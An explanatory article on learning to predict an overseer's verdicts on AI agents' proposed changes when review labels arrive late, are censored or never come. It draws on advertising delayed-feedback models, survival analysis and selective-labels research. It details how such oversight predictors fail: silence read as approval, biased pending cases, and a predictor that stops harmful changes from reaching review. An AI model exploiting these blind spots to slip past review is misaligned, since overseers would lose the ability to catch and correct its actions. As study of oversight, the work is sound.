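# Learning to predict an overseer's judgments when the labels arrive days or months late

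## Why careful verdicts arrive late, and what it means to predict them

A verdict predictor is a model that estimates, for each action an AI system takes or proposes, the probability that the system's overseer would object to it. The overseer may be a person, a panel or an institution, and the verdict is its judgment after full deliberation. The model produces its estimate in a fraction of a second, while the overseer may need weeks to reach a verdict. But the model has to learn from the overseer's past verdicts, which are just as slow to arrive. While those verdicts are pending, the AI system keeps acting, some cases drop out of review, and the overseer's standards may shift.

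Careful verdicts arrive late partly because they take work. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) distinguish fast judgments from slow ones by how long they take and whether people use outside information. A fast judgment takes most people about 30 seconds or less. A slow one can require step-by-step reasoning, research, experiments and discussion, as with a jury's verdict or a doctor's advice after a thorough examination. Ought, the research group that ran the project with Oxford University, gives the example on its web page *Predicting Slow Judgments* of Mitt Romney's claim that as governor of Massachusetts he had cut the state government, not just slowed its growth. Anyone can guess in seconds whether that is true, but a confident judgment takes research, and Ought estimates that one could take five hours.

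Other verdicts depend on later events, so adding reviewers does not make them arrive sooner. When a programmer commits a change to a code base (records it there), nobody can yet know whether it contains a fault. *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Cabral, Minku and colleagues, 2019) measured how long faults took to surface in ten open-source projects, a delay known as verification latency. The longest delay was 4,210 days, or 11.5 years, but *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes the 2019 paper's finding that the medians were typically close to 90 days or lower.

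Verdicts also arrive late because cases wait in a queue. A case that needs five hours of work can be decided within a day, or after two months if 400 other cases are ahead of it. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes a growing queue at Apache DataFusion, open-source software for querying data that Lamb helps to maintain. About 300 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) were open in the summer of 2026, and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of the new ones came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human checking, and notes that a pull request now takes much less effort to create than to review.

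Larger samples show a similar pattern. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers to estimate that successive AI coding tools together raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. The paper attributes the gap to human bottlenecks. Review is presumably one of them, but the headline figures do not separate it from the others. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one multinational software company, where the median respondent reviews code for 6 to 10 hours a week. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. That is the slow part of the job, and a tool that catches small errors does little to shorten it. Using AI for review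 was also not associated with less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and perhaps the most overloaded teams are the ones that turn to AI reviewers, but it gives no sign that the review backlog will soon shrink on its own.

If there are many actions and few verdicts, one option is to have the overseer judge some of the cases and train a model to predict the verdicts on the rest. Evans and colleagues wanted to supplement the few slow verdicts with quick judgments, which are easier to collect. Paul Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* proposes that a system act on the feedback it predicts, even if the real feedback comes long after the decision. The risk, as Evans and colleagues observe, is that models of slow judgments may do reasonably well on most cases and still make large errors on the demanding ones, where careful review matters most.

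### Labels, calibration and squared error

In a hypothetical company, AI agents propose 1,000 software changes each month, and a review panel that deliberated fully on every change would object to 100 of them. At five hours a change, the panel would need 5,000 hours a month. If each member gave 6 to 10 hours a week, it would need about 115 to 190 members.

The company therefore trains a predictor by supervised learning, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues, 2025) describes as inferring rules from data that a person has labelled beforehand. Each training example pairs a description of a case, such as the changed code and its stated purpose, with a label that is 1 if the panel objected and 0 if it did not. The label records what the panel decided, which may differ from what was in fact harmful. If the panel consistently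 misses some kind of harm, a perfect predictor of its verdicts will miss it too.

The predictor outputs a probability, which is commonly checked in two ways. The first is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated predictor gives each of a set of changes a 10% chance of drawing an objection, one in ten of them does. The second is squared error, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is the label (1 for an objection, 0 for none). A prediction of 10% has a squared error of 0.81 if the panel objects and 0.01 if it does not. The average squared error over many cases is called the Brier score.

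Squared error rewards honest probabilities, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose the panel objects to a share q of some kind of change, and the predictor gives each of them the probability p. The average squared error is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p. The term before it, (p − q)², is zero only when p equals q, so the predictor scores best by stating the true frequency. A predictor trained on misleading labels states the wrong p, which worsens its score by (p − q)².

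Calibration alone is a weak demand, as three imaginary predictors for the company's 1,000 monthly changes show.

| Stated probability of an objection | Calibrated? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for every change | No | 0.100 |
| 10% for every change | Yes | 0.090 |
| 40% for 200 changes, which draw 80 objections; 2.5% for the other 800, which draw 20 | Yes | 0.0675 |

The predictor in the middle row is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which changes deserve a closer look. Measuring accuracy would not show the difference between the three predictors. None ever gives a probability above 50%, so each one's yes-or-no prediction is always "no objection", which is right for 900 out of 1,000 changes.

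Calibration often fails in practice. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, tested three published predictors of faulty software changes on data from two projects, in which 8% and 13% of the changes were faulty. The typical gap between predicted probability and observed frequency ranged from 2% to 35%. With so few faulty changes, a gap at the upper end makes the predicted probability nearly useless as a guide to risk. Engineers can sometimes correct this by fitting a curve that maps the model's outputs to better probabilities, and in these tests one such method, Platt scaling, helped the worst models most. But fitting the curve requires labelled cases that the model did not train on, so if verdicts take months to arrive, the correction does too.

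### From action to retraining

One change at the invented company might go like this.

| Day | Event | What the company knows of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An agent proposes to keep backup copies for a shorter time | Nothing |
| 0 | The predictor gives an 8% chance of an objection | A provisional prediction |
| 12 | The change reaches the front of the panel's queue | The verdict takes more than 12 days |
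| 12–75 | Reviewers read the code, try to restore lost data, consult a lawyer and wait for the quarterly accounts | The verdict takes longer than the days elapsed so far |
| 76 | The panel objects | The label is 1 |
| 90 | Engineers retrain the predictor | The case begins to affect new predictions |

The label delay, the time between the action and the verdict's arrival, is 76 days, but the predictor doesn't learn from the verdict until day 90. By then the agents have proposed about 3,000 more changes. If dozens of those changes shorten backups in the same way, the predictor has probably given each of them a low chance of an objection too.

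Researchers who predict software faults imitate this timeline in their experiments. *KG-Commit* (2026) leaves a gap of g changes between the change the model must judge and the latest change with a known label, so when change j arrives, labels exist only up to change j − g − 1. With a gap of 3,000, a model judging change 10,000 can have learned only from changes up to 6,999. Without the gap, the model would train on information that nobody had at the time, and Cabral and colleagues report earlier work in which this made predictors look better than they were.

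A fixed gap is a simplification, because in practice a quick verdict on a new case can arrive before a slow one on an old case. *IRJIT* (2022), also about software faults, describes several ways a change can get its label. A faulty change gets its true label early if someone finds the fault soon. A change with no known fault is labeled "clean" after a set waiting time, called the observation window, and gets a corrected label if a fault turns up later. A review panel is easier to learn from in one respect, because it reports its approvals as well as its objections. There is no such report when software has no faults, so researchers have to decide how long to wait before labeling it clean.

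### Late, censored, missing or noisy

An empty or mistaken entry in the training data can have four different causes, and they call for different remedies.

A late label does eventually arrive, but until then the predictor has to work with older knowledge. The software fault that surfaced after 4,210 days is an extreme case. For eleven and a half years, nothing in the project's records showed that the change was faulty.

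A censored label is one that had not arrived when observation stopped. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied 33,596 pull requests from AI coding agents. By the end of data collection, maintainers had merged 71.5% of them, 21.6% had closed without a merge, and the remaining 6.9%, about 2,300, were still open. If one of these had been open for 40 days, we know only that its decision takes more than 40 days, not what the decision will be. Discarding the open cases would bias the data toward quick decisions, because slow ones are more likely to be still pending. Most of the decisions in this study involved little deliberation. For the agent OpenAI Codex, the median time to a decision was under an hour. A panel that deliberates for months would have a much larger share of its cases open on any given day.

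Some labels will never arrive. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 20,621 of the 33,596 pull requests in the same public collection, or 61%. Some maintainers may have looked without leaving a trace, and some of the open pull requests may yet get a review. But only 6.9% of the total were still open, so more than half of all the pull requests must have reached a decision with no review on record. People took part in the recorded reviews of 5,350, about 16%, and AI agents alone did the other recorded reviews. A missing label differs in practice from a late one, because only a decision to review the case can produce it. Oliveira and colleagues' definition hides this difference by classing a label that never comes as a special case of delay, with an infinite wait.

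A noisy label is one that has arrived but is wrong. While preparing their data, Duma and colleagues noticed that some pull requests labelled as human work came from automated agents, and they removed 1,044 from the human group. Those labels concerned authorship, but verdicts can also be wrong. A tired reviewer may approve a change that the full panel would have rejected, and adding a second reviewer would do more to correct that error than waiting another month.

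Careless record-keeping can turn censored labels into noisy ones. Suppose the company's engineers enter "no objection" for every change still under review after 30 days. Every wrong entry would be a missed objection, so the errors would all run in the same direction. The backup change would have gone into the training data as approved, 46 days before the panel objected to it.

This raises three questions for anyone who plans to rely on a verdict predictor. How do late labels bias its estimates? How much of that bias can better methods or better data correct, and under what assumptions? When, if ever, should a system act on the predicted verdict before the real one arrives?

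## Silence is not approval: censored labels and models of waiting time

Some review panels announce only their objections. A company with such a panel never receives a label of 0 (no objection), so its engineers have to infer approval from silence, which is unreliable for recent cases. Suppose the panel eventually objects to 10% of changes, and its objections take 30 days on average. Suppose also that the delays follow an exponential distribution, so an outstanding objection is as likely to arrive the next day after a 50-day wait as after a five-day wait. The chance that an objection is still outstanding after e days is then exp(−e/m), where m is the mean delay.

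After 30 days, 63% of the objections to a batch of changes have arrived. For changes made at a steady rate over the last 30 days, only 37% of the objections have arrived so far. If the engineers count every silent case as approved, they will measure an objection rate of 3.7% for the latest month, when the true rate is 10%.

A predictor trained on that month's labels would learn to predict a 3.7% chance of objection, and the usual checks might miss the error. The predictor would look perfectly calibrated when tested on the same labels. Even when tested on the final verdicts, its average squared error would be only (0.10 − 0.037)², or about 0.004, higher than the 0.09 it would get by predicting the true rate. Yet it would lead the company to expect 37 objections a month when 100 are coming. More data of the same kind would not help because, as *MTL-MHOL* (2026) notes in a study of purchases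 after clicks on advertisements, a label read at a cutoff can be lower than the final label but never higher.

Silence does carry some evidence of approval, and the amount depends on the age of the case. Let p be the share of changes that eventually draw an objection, and take a batch of changes that are all e days old. A share 1 − p will never draw an objection, and a share p·exp(−e/m) will draw one that has not arrived yet. Together these make up all the silent cases, so the chance that a silent case is objectionable is

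p·exp(−e/m) / (1 − p + p·exp(−e/m)).

With the panel's figures, this comes to 10% on day 0, 3.9% on day 30 and 0.6% on day 90. The engineers can treat silence as approval with little risk after three months, but an hour of silence gives them almost no information.

A panel that reports its approvals too removes the guesswork about silence, but the data can still mislead. Suppose approvals take 10 days on average and objections take 60, because reviewers investigate longer before they reject something. Of 1,000 changes proposed 30 days ago, the company would then see roughly this:

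| Eventual verdict | Review finished by day 30 | Still pending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Objection | 39 | 61 | 100 |
| Share of objections | 4.4% | 57.5% | 10% |

Engineers who drop the pending cases and train only on the finished reviews will learn an objection rate of 4.4%, hardly better than the 3.9% they would get by counting the pending cases as approvals. Dropping the pending cases would be harmless only if, among changes with the same recorded features, objections took as long as approvals.

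Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, tested both shortcuts in a simulation where one kind of label arrived six times as fast as the other and 71% of labels arrived in time. With 6,400 examples, classifiers trained either way still had error rates about 2.5 percentage points above that of the best classifier of their type, and they had stopped improving.

Weighting the finished cases worked better. In the panel's example, only 39% of objections finish within 30 days, so each finished objection should count as 1/0.39, or about 2.5 cases. For approvals the share is 95%, so each finished approval counts as 1.05. The weighted totals match the true counts of 100 objections and 900 approvals. In Gaikwad's simulation, weights of this kind reduced the excess error to zero.

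### Estimating the wait when some waits are unfinished

To set such weights, the engineers must estimate how long verdicts take, using data in which the slowest verdicts are missing. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because those patients' survival times are censored. The standard remedy is an estimator that Kaplan and Meier published in 1958. It divides the wait into short stretches and, for each one, uses every case still under observation when the stretch began.

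Suppose agents proposed 100 changes 60 days ago and another 100 changes 30 days ago. The panel decided 120 of the 200 within 30 days, so a review has a 40% chance of lasting longer than that. Of the older changes, 40 were still pending at day 30, and the panel decided 10 of those by day 60. A review that has lasted 30 days therefore has a 75% chance of lasting past day 60, and the overall chance of a review lasting that long is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%. The newer changes are used only to estimate the first 30 days, so nobody has to guess how their reviews will end. If the engineers had discarded all 70 pending cases, they would have concluded that no review takes longer than 60 days.

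The estimator doesn't require the delay distribution to have a particular shape, but it assumes that recent cases will wait as long as older ones did, which fails if the queue has grown.

The same method can also estimate the objection rate. If the panel reports only objections, the engineers track the share of changes that have drawn no objection so far. This share starts at 100% and levels off at 90%, the approval rate. If the panel reports both verdicts, then for each stretch they multiply the chance that a review is still pending by the share of pending reviews that end in an objection during that stretch. Adding up these products gives the share of all changes that have drawn an objection by a given age. In the example with slow objections, the sum is 3.9% at day 30 and 9.5% at day 180, and it approaches 10%. No amount of data on cases younger than 30 days can show how much further the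 sum will rise.

### Chapelle's delayed feedback model

These curves describe groups of cases, but a verdict predictor needs a probability for each change. Advertising companies have worked on that version of the problem for years. Many are paid only if a person who clicks on an advertisement goes on to buy something or take another agreed action, known as a conversion. A purchase may come weeks after the click, and the company is never told when someone decides not to buy. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle proposed fitting two models together, one for whether a conversion will happen and one for how long it takes.

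The model applies directly to a panel that reports only objections. For a change with features x, let p(x) be the probability that it eventually draws an objection, and let λ(x) be the rate at which such an objection arrives, so the mean delay is 1/λ(x). Chapelle models p(x) with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. A second weighted sum determines λ(x).

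Training looks for the weights that make the observed data most probable. For an objection to arrive after d days, the change must be objectionable and the delay must be d, so the case contributes

p(x) · λ(x)·exp(−λ(x)d).

A case that is still silent at age e is either acceptable or has an objection on the way. It contributes

1 − p(x) + p(x)·exp(−λ(x)e).

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these contributions, one for each case.

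This model differs from ordinary logistic regression in its expression for silent cases. On day 0 the expression equals 1 whatever p(x) is, so a brand-new case has no influence on the predictor. As the case ages, the expression approaches 1 − p(x), the contribution of a case with a confirmed label of 0. This means no one has to choose a day after which silence counts as approval.

Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, fit a successor of this model by alternating between two steps. They use the current estimates to compute each silent case's chance of a later conversion, by the same reasoning as the formula above. Then they refit the model, counting each silent case as that fraction of a conversion, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. In the panel's training data, a change that has been silent for 30 days would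 count as 0.039 of an objection and 0.961 of an approval.

In *Display advertising*, Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017) propose a faster correction. They fit a logistic regression that counts silence as a negative label, estimate the delays separately, and then correct the regression for the share of conversions that should have arrived by each case's age. For the panel, this means dividing 3.7% by 37%. With about 100 features, their method took 2 minutes of computing time on average, compared with 42 for Chapelle's. On real advertising data, Chapelle's method also often failed to reach a stable answer in the first two weeks, when it had few conversions to learn from.

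### Testing the assumptions

Real delays are seldom exponential. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that conversion delays vary between advertisers, are sometimes very long, often fit no standard family of distributions and can change over time. A review panel's delays could easily be as irregular, with a burst of verdicts after each weekly meeting and a long gap over the holidays.

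Safari and colleagues simulated about 8,500 clicks, with an average conversion probability of about 30% and a mean delay of four days. Counting silence as negative still left the average estimate about 5 percentage points off after two months. When the delays were exponential, Chapelle's model came closest to the truth among the methods usable in practice. When they followed a different distribution, its bias persisted as data accumulated, while the bias of the less compute-intensive correction nearly disappeared. Chapelle's model also did poorly when conversions were both rare (10%) and slow (seven days on average). It may do poorly for the review panel too, because the panel's objections are just as rare and several times slower.

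Yoshikawa and Imai dropped the exponential assumption. Their model places points at equal intervals in time and lets the arrival rate around each point depend on the features of the case, so the distribution of delays can have several peaks. They tested it on advertising data that Chapelle had used, training on three days of clicks at a time. The table gives the log loss, which measures error in the predicted probabilities (lower is better).

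| Model | All campaigns | Recent campaigns only |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as negative | 0.357 | 0.282 |
| Chapelle's model | 0.345 | 0.369 |
| Yoshikawa and Imai's model | 0.344 | 0.258 |

On recent campaigns, Chapelle's correction did worse than no correction. It still ranked the clicks slightly better than the uncorrected model did, so its main fault was the size of its probabilities. The test may exaggerate that fault, because Yoshikawa and Imai also counted any purchase after the test period as no purchase, which penalized models for correctly predicting late purchases.

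A panel that reports approvals raises a further problem. Chapelle's model has delays only for conversions, since a decision not to buy never arrives. Engineers who fit a single delay distribution to approvals and objections alike assume that the delay is independent of the verdict once the features are known. In the earlier example, they would give a case still pending on day 30 a 4.4% chance of an objection, when the truth is 57.5%. They can avoid this by estimating separate delays for each verdict. A pending case of age e then contributes

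p·S₁(e) + (1 − p)·S₀(e),

where S₁(e) is the chance that an objection takes longer than e days and S₀(e) is the same chance for an approval. Better features help too. If changes that touch customer data are both slower to review and more likely to fail, recording that a change touches customer data removes part of the link between delay and verdict.

The engineers should measure this link, because it can be positive or negative. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* that the groups of users who bought most often on the Chinese shopping app Taobao also bought soonest. A panel that rejects blatant faults within hours would show the same pattern, and its finished reviews would overstate the objection rate.

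The hardest assumption to satisfy is that someone has watched for long enough to tell "later" from "never". Compare two imaginary panels that report only objections:

| | Objections by day 3 | By day 30 | By day 90 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A (mean delay 30 days) | 0.95% | 6.3% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Panel B (mean delay 60 days) | 0.98% | 7.9% | 15.5% | 20% |

After three days the panels are almost impossible to tell apart, although B will object to twice as many changes. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the video company Kuaishou, states the general point as an equation in which the conversion rate seen in a short window equals the final rate multiplied by the share of conversions that arrive within the window. No method can recover both factors from their product alone.

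Advertisers avoid part of this difficulty by counting only purchases made within a set time. Criteo, an advertising company whose click records many of these studies use, describes one of its datasets as recording whether a purchase followed within 30 days of the click. Later purchases count as no purchase, so every label is final after 30 days. An overseer's objection still matters however late it arrives, so a similar limit would mislabel late objections as approvals. If objections take 60 days on average, a 30-day limit would mislabel 61% of them, and even a 180-day limit would mislabel 5%.

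Chapelle's model also assumes that a positive label never reverts to a negative one. But purchases can be refunded, and Luo and colleagues handle this by also modeling the delay between purchase and refund. A model of a panel whose objections can be appealed would need something similar.

### Fresh labels or complete ones

If every label is final after 30 days, the simplest policy is to wait 30 days and then train on correct labels, but the model then gets no training data from the latest month. In Criteo data from 2020, *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) finds that 58.7% of conversions arrived on the first day and the rest were spread over the following weeks. Waiting for the rest therefore withholds many labels that are already correct. Advertising companies are reluctant to do that because behaviour changes quickly. According to *Addressing Delayed Feedback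 for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), Twitter trained its advertising models continuously on new data because special events and new campaigns could shift click rates sharply.

The opposite policy is to enter every case as a negative at once and add a corrected copy if a positive label arrives later. For 1,000 of the review panel's changes, the training data would eventually hold 1,000 zeros and 100 ones. The objection rate in these data is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, instead of the true 10%, because each objectionable change appears twice. Importance weights restore the 10% rate by weighting each label by its true frequency divided by its frequency in the training data. Here the weights are 0.10/0.091 = 1.1 for ones and 0.90/0.909 = 0.99 for zeros.

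The true frequencies aren't known in advance, so a separate model has to estimate the weights from older cases with complete labels. The corrections also come late. In *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out that each false negative misleads the model until its correction arrives. They note that a sales promotion makes this much worse, because clicks surge at once while most purchases follow later. AI agents that propose thousands of changes overnight would have the same effect on a verdict predictor, because the changes would be labeled zero at first and the objections would arrive weeks later.

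Yang and colleagues therefore combine the two policies. Their system waits for a limited time before labeling a case. The wait can be longer for expensive goods, which people take longer to decide on. The system then trains on whatever label it has, adds a corrected copy if a conversion arrives later, and weights both kinds of label. They show that errors in the estimated weights do less harm when the wait is longer, because fewer negatives are false.

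Two benchmarks from 2026 compare these policies using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen conversion above a randomly chosen non-conversion. The table shows how much of the gap each method closed between a simple baseline and an ideal model that learns the final labels without delay.

| Method | Luo and colleagues, Taobao data | Li and colleagues, Criteo data |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's model | not tested | 17.5% |
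| Wait for complete labels, update daily | 47% | not tested |
| Wait, then weight, with no later correction | not tested | 34% |
| Count silence as negative, correct later | 64–66% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 70% | 44% |
| The benchmark authors' own method | 77% | 82% |

The columns have different baselines, so only comparisons within a column make sense. Luo and colleagues' baseline on the Taobao data is a model that never updates after its initial training. Li and colleagues' baseline on the Criteo data labels each click after an hour and never corrects the label. The absolute differences are also small, with AUC ranging from 0.722 to 0.756 for Taobao and from 0.835 to 0.843 for Criteo.

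In the Taobao column, the method that waited for complete labels did worst, even though a conversion label there is final after three days. Part of the difference may be because this method updated once a day, while the others updated continuously. Still, the result suggests that in fast-moving markets a model gains more from recent labels than it loses from their errors, provided that something corrects those errors.

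The Kuaishou method did best on Criteo partly because it uses recent clicks, labeled after an hour, to train only the model of whether a conversion will happen, and late conversions to train only the model of how long it takes. The method also accounts for shifts in volume, which distort the delays that a company sees. If agents proposed twice as many changes this month as last, quick objections to the new changes will make up a larger share of the objections received, and the panel will seem to have sped up. In an eight-day live test, the method moved the ratio of predicted to actual conversions from 0.961 to 0.990.

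That ratio is a better measure than AUC for a verdict predictor, and the two can disagree. In *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted how much money a shopper would spend in the week after a click. A model trained immediately on partial totals ranked shoppers better than one that waited seven days for the final totals (AUC 0.817 against 0.806), but it came within 20% of the true amount slightly less often (24.95% of cases against 25.56%). A predictor trained on fresh labels may likewise rank changes well enough to decide which ones the panel should review first, but give probabilities that are too low to act on.

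The best length for the observation window varies just as much. Luo and colleagues tried conversion windows from about 4 minutes to 6 hours and got the best results at 72 minutes. On Criteo, the older methods that Li and colleagues at Kuaishou tested improved steadily as the window grew from 1 to 24 hours, while the results of their own method barely changed. In Gaikwad's simple model of the choice, a longer wait reduces the share of wrong labels but also leaves fewer usable cases when the period for collecting data is fixed. In a simulation built on that model, the excess error fell from 6.8 percentage points with no wait to almost zero at a wait of 6 time units, then rose again with longer waits.

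A review panel should not copy a window of 72 minutes. The advertising datasets contain millions of clicks, most conversions come quickly, and every correction is complete within a month. The hypothetical company gets 1,000 cases and about 100 objections a month, so its estimates of delays and weights will be much noisier. It also has less need for a window, because if the panel reports both verdicts, a pending case can stay in the data as pending, with a probability that changes as it ages. The argument for a short wait then depends mostly on how fast the panel's standards change.

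### What a missing label reveals

The share of labels received is a poor measure of how much the company knows. In the original example, a panel that reports only objections will have sent labels for just 6% of changes after 30 days. But the company has also learned about the other 94%, because the panel's silence has lowered their chance of an objection from 10% to 3.9%.

Gaikwad measures it with a quantity named effective coverage, the share of the initial uncertainty about verdicts that the observations remove. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. For an objection probability p it equals −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), which is zero when the verdict is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is 50%. For cases with the same features,

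effective coverage = 1 − (share without a label × entropy of a case without a label) / (entropy of a new case).

A new case with a 10% chance of an objection has an entropy of 0.325. The formula gives very different results for the two reporting arrangements.

| Situation on day 30 | Labels received | Chance of objection without a label | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only objections reported, mean delay 30 days | 6% | 3.9% | 52% |
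| Both verdicts reported, approvals averaging 10 days and objections 60 | 89% | 57.5% | 78% |

When the panel reports both verdicts, effective coverage is lower than the share of labels received because the cases still pending are the hard ones. Each has an entropy of 0.68, about twice that of a new case, so the missing 11% of labels hold 22% of the original uncertainty. The pending status is still a valuable warning, and an engineer who sees a rise from 10% to 57.5% might well stop the change. But that rise also makes the verdict harder to guess, and effective coverage measures only how much uncertainty remains.

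Gaikwad also tested whether informative delays reduce the amount of data a learner needs. In the simulation, exactly half the labels arrived in every condition. The learner needed 3,200 cases to come within one percentage point of the best error rate when the delay was unrelated to the label, and 1,600 when the two were strongly related. On the Criteo records, where the final labels can be checked, effective coverage was about 45% after 12 hours and 98% after 30 days.

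The simulated learner knew the exact probability of a positive label for every combination of features and waiting status, which no company knows. Gaikwad's upper bounds rest on the same oracle assumption. For pending cases, the missing labels would have revealed this probability. Errors in it add directly to the bounds on the learner's error, and Gaikwad leaves open when a learner can estimate it reliably. Gaikwad also leaves open whether any learner can make full use of effective coverage when one verdict is much rarer than the other. With balanced verdicts, effective coverage is at most 2.5 times the share of labels received. In the objections-only example it is about eight times that share, well within the range where this question is unresolved.

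If the engineers thought that objections took 30 days on average when they took 60, they would give a case still pending on day 30 a 45% chance of an objection instead of 57.5%. They could correct this error with data from the first 30 days only if they also assumed how delays are distributed after that. They can estimate the missing probability directly from older cases whose reviews have ended, provided that the panel reviewed every one of them and still works at about the same pace.

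## Verdicts that never come: who gets reviewed

Few organizations review every case, so some labels never arrive. How much the missing labels harm a verdict predictor depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three possibilities.

Labels are *missing completely at random* if the reason they are missing has nothing to do with the case. If a disk failure destroys 50 of the panel's 1,000 verdicts, the company has slightly less data but can still estimate the objection rate without bias from the rest.

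Labels are *missing at random*, a confusing name, when their absence depends only on what the company has recorded about the case. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, state the condition as follows: once we know a case's attributes, whether it has a label gives no further information about the outcome. Suppose the panel reviews every change that touches customer data and a random tenth of the others. The reviewed changes are riskier than average, but engineers can estimate the objection rate separately for each group and then weight each rate by the group's share of all changes.

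Labels are *missing not at random* if the reason they are missing is linked to the verdict in a way that the records don't capture. Suppose managers exempt changes from review mostly when they privately expect trouble. If reviewed, the exempted changes would draw more objections than other changes with identical records. Pending reviews can cause the same problem, since objections may take longer than approvals.

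Engineers cannot tell from the records alone whether labels are missing at random or not at random, because checking would require the missing labels. They have to know how cases reach the panel, or control that process themselves.

### Selective labels

Often a verdict is missing because someone decided that the case didn't need one. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, formalized this for machine learning, using bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if a judge releases them. Judges try to release low-risk people, so released defendants are not a random sample, and a model that does well on them may do badly on the rest. The core difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for judging a new decision system come from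 the system it is supposed to improve.

Medical researchers met the problem much earlier. Doctors usually order an invasive test only if a patient's symptoms or earlier results look worrying, so nobody learns how many of the other patients were ill. The resulting error in estimates of diagnostic accuracy is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) cites papers on it from 1978 and 1983. Lenders see repayments only from applicants who got a loan. They use the term "reject inference" for attempts to estimate how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

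Selective labels can make a performance measure meaningless. Suppose the company's predictor flags 100 of 1,000 changes, and the panel reviews only those and objects to 55. The predictor appears to have caught every objectionable change, but it would appear so however many it missed, because the panel never reviews the changes it doesn't flag. If the panel would have objected to 45 of the other 900, the true catch rate is 55%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves the equivalent for lending. If a lender tests whether creditworthy people in two groups are equally likely to get a loan, but looks only at people who got one, the measured gap is always zero.

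If the company assumes nothing about the 900 unreviewed changes, it knows only that between 55 and 955 of the 1,000 are objectionable. Some questions can still be answered with limits this wide. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues show how to test whether any values of the missing labels would put an algorithm already in use on the best achievable trade-off between the two. If none would, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

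Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers to recover some of the missing information. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the lenient judges release some people whom the strict ones would have jailed, and the court sees what those people do. A company could use the same method if some managers send changes to review more readily than others, but it would still learn nothing about the kinds of change that no manager sends to review.

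### A predictor that censors its own training data

The problem gets worse when the predictor chooses which cases to review. Suppose the company reviews only flagged changes and retrains the predictor on the verdicts. If the predictor rates a harmless kind of change as risky, the panel reviews those changes and approves them, and retraining lowers the rating. But if it rates a harmful kind of change as safe, the panel never sees those changes, so the training data contains no objections to them and the rating stays the same. Over successive rounds, the predictor's accuracy on reviewed changes can improve as false alarms disappear, even though it misses as many objections as before.

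*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, shows how bad this can get. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, as when loan applicants alter their finances to suit a lender's scoring rule. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that a lender who keeps retraining on the newest data will settle on a stable model, one that best fits the population it produces. Their result requires that the population not react too strongly to changes in the model. It also assumes the lender sees every applicant's label.

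Valdrighi and colleagues prove that without this last assumption, a single round of retraining on accepted cases can put the model as far from the right answer as the range of permitted models allows, even if the population does not react at all. Their proof is a small example that is easy to adapt to a review panel. Suppose every change is objectionable, and 10% of changes are of type A and 90% are of type B. The model has a single weight θ between 0 and 5. It gives type A an objection probability of 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and type B a probability of 1/(1 + exp(θ)), so raising θ raises the estimate for type A and lowers it for type B.

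With labels for every change, the best weight is 0, which gives both types a probability of 50%. A higher weight would fit type A better but type B worse, and type B is nine times as common. If the company reviews only changes with an estimate of at least 50%, then under any positive weight only type A reaches the panel. The panel objects to all of it, and retraining pushes the weight up to 5. The model then gives type B changes a 0.7% chance of an objection, although the panel would object to all of them.

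This worst case depends on a model so rigid that it can't raise one estimate without lowering the other. A more flexible model could rate the two types separately, and then nothing would push its estimate for type B down, but an estimate that started too low would stay too low.

The same paper proposes a more cautious way to retrain. For each unlabeled case, engineers set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a positive label, and the training objective uses the less favorable of the two. The resulting model is within a bounded distance of the stable model that full labels would have produced. The bound is smaller when fewer cases lack labels and when the limits are closer together.

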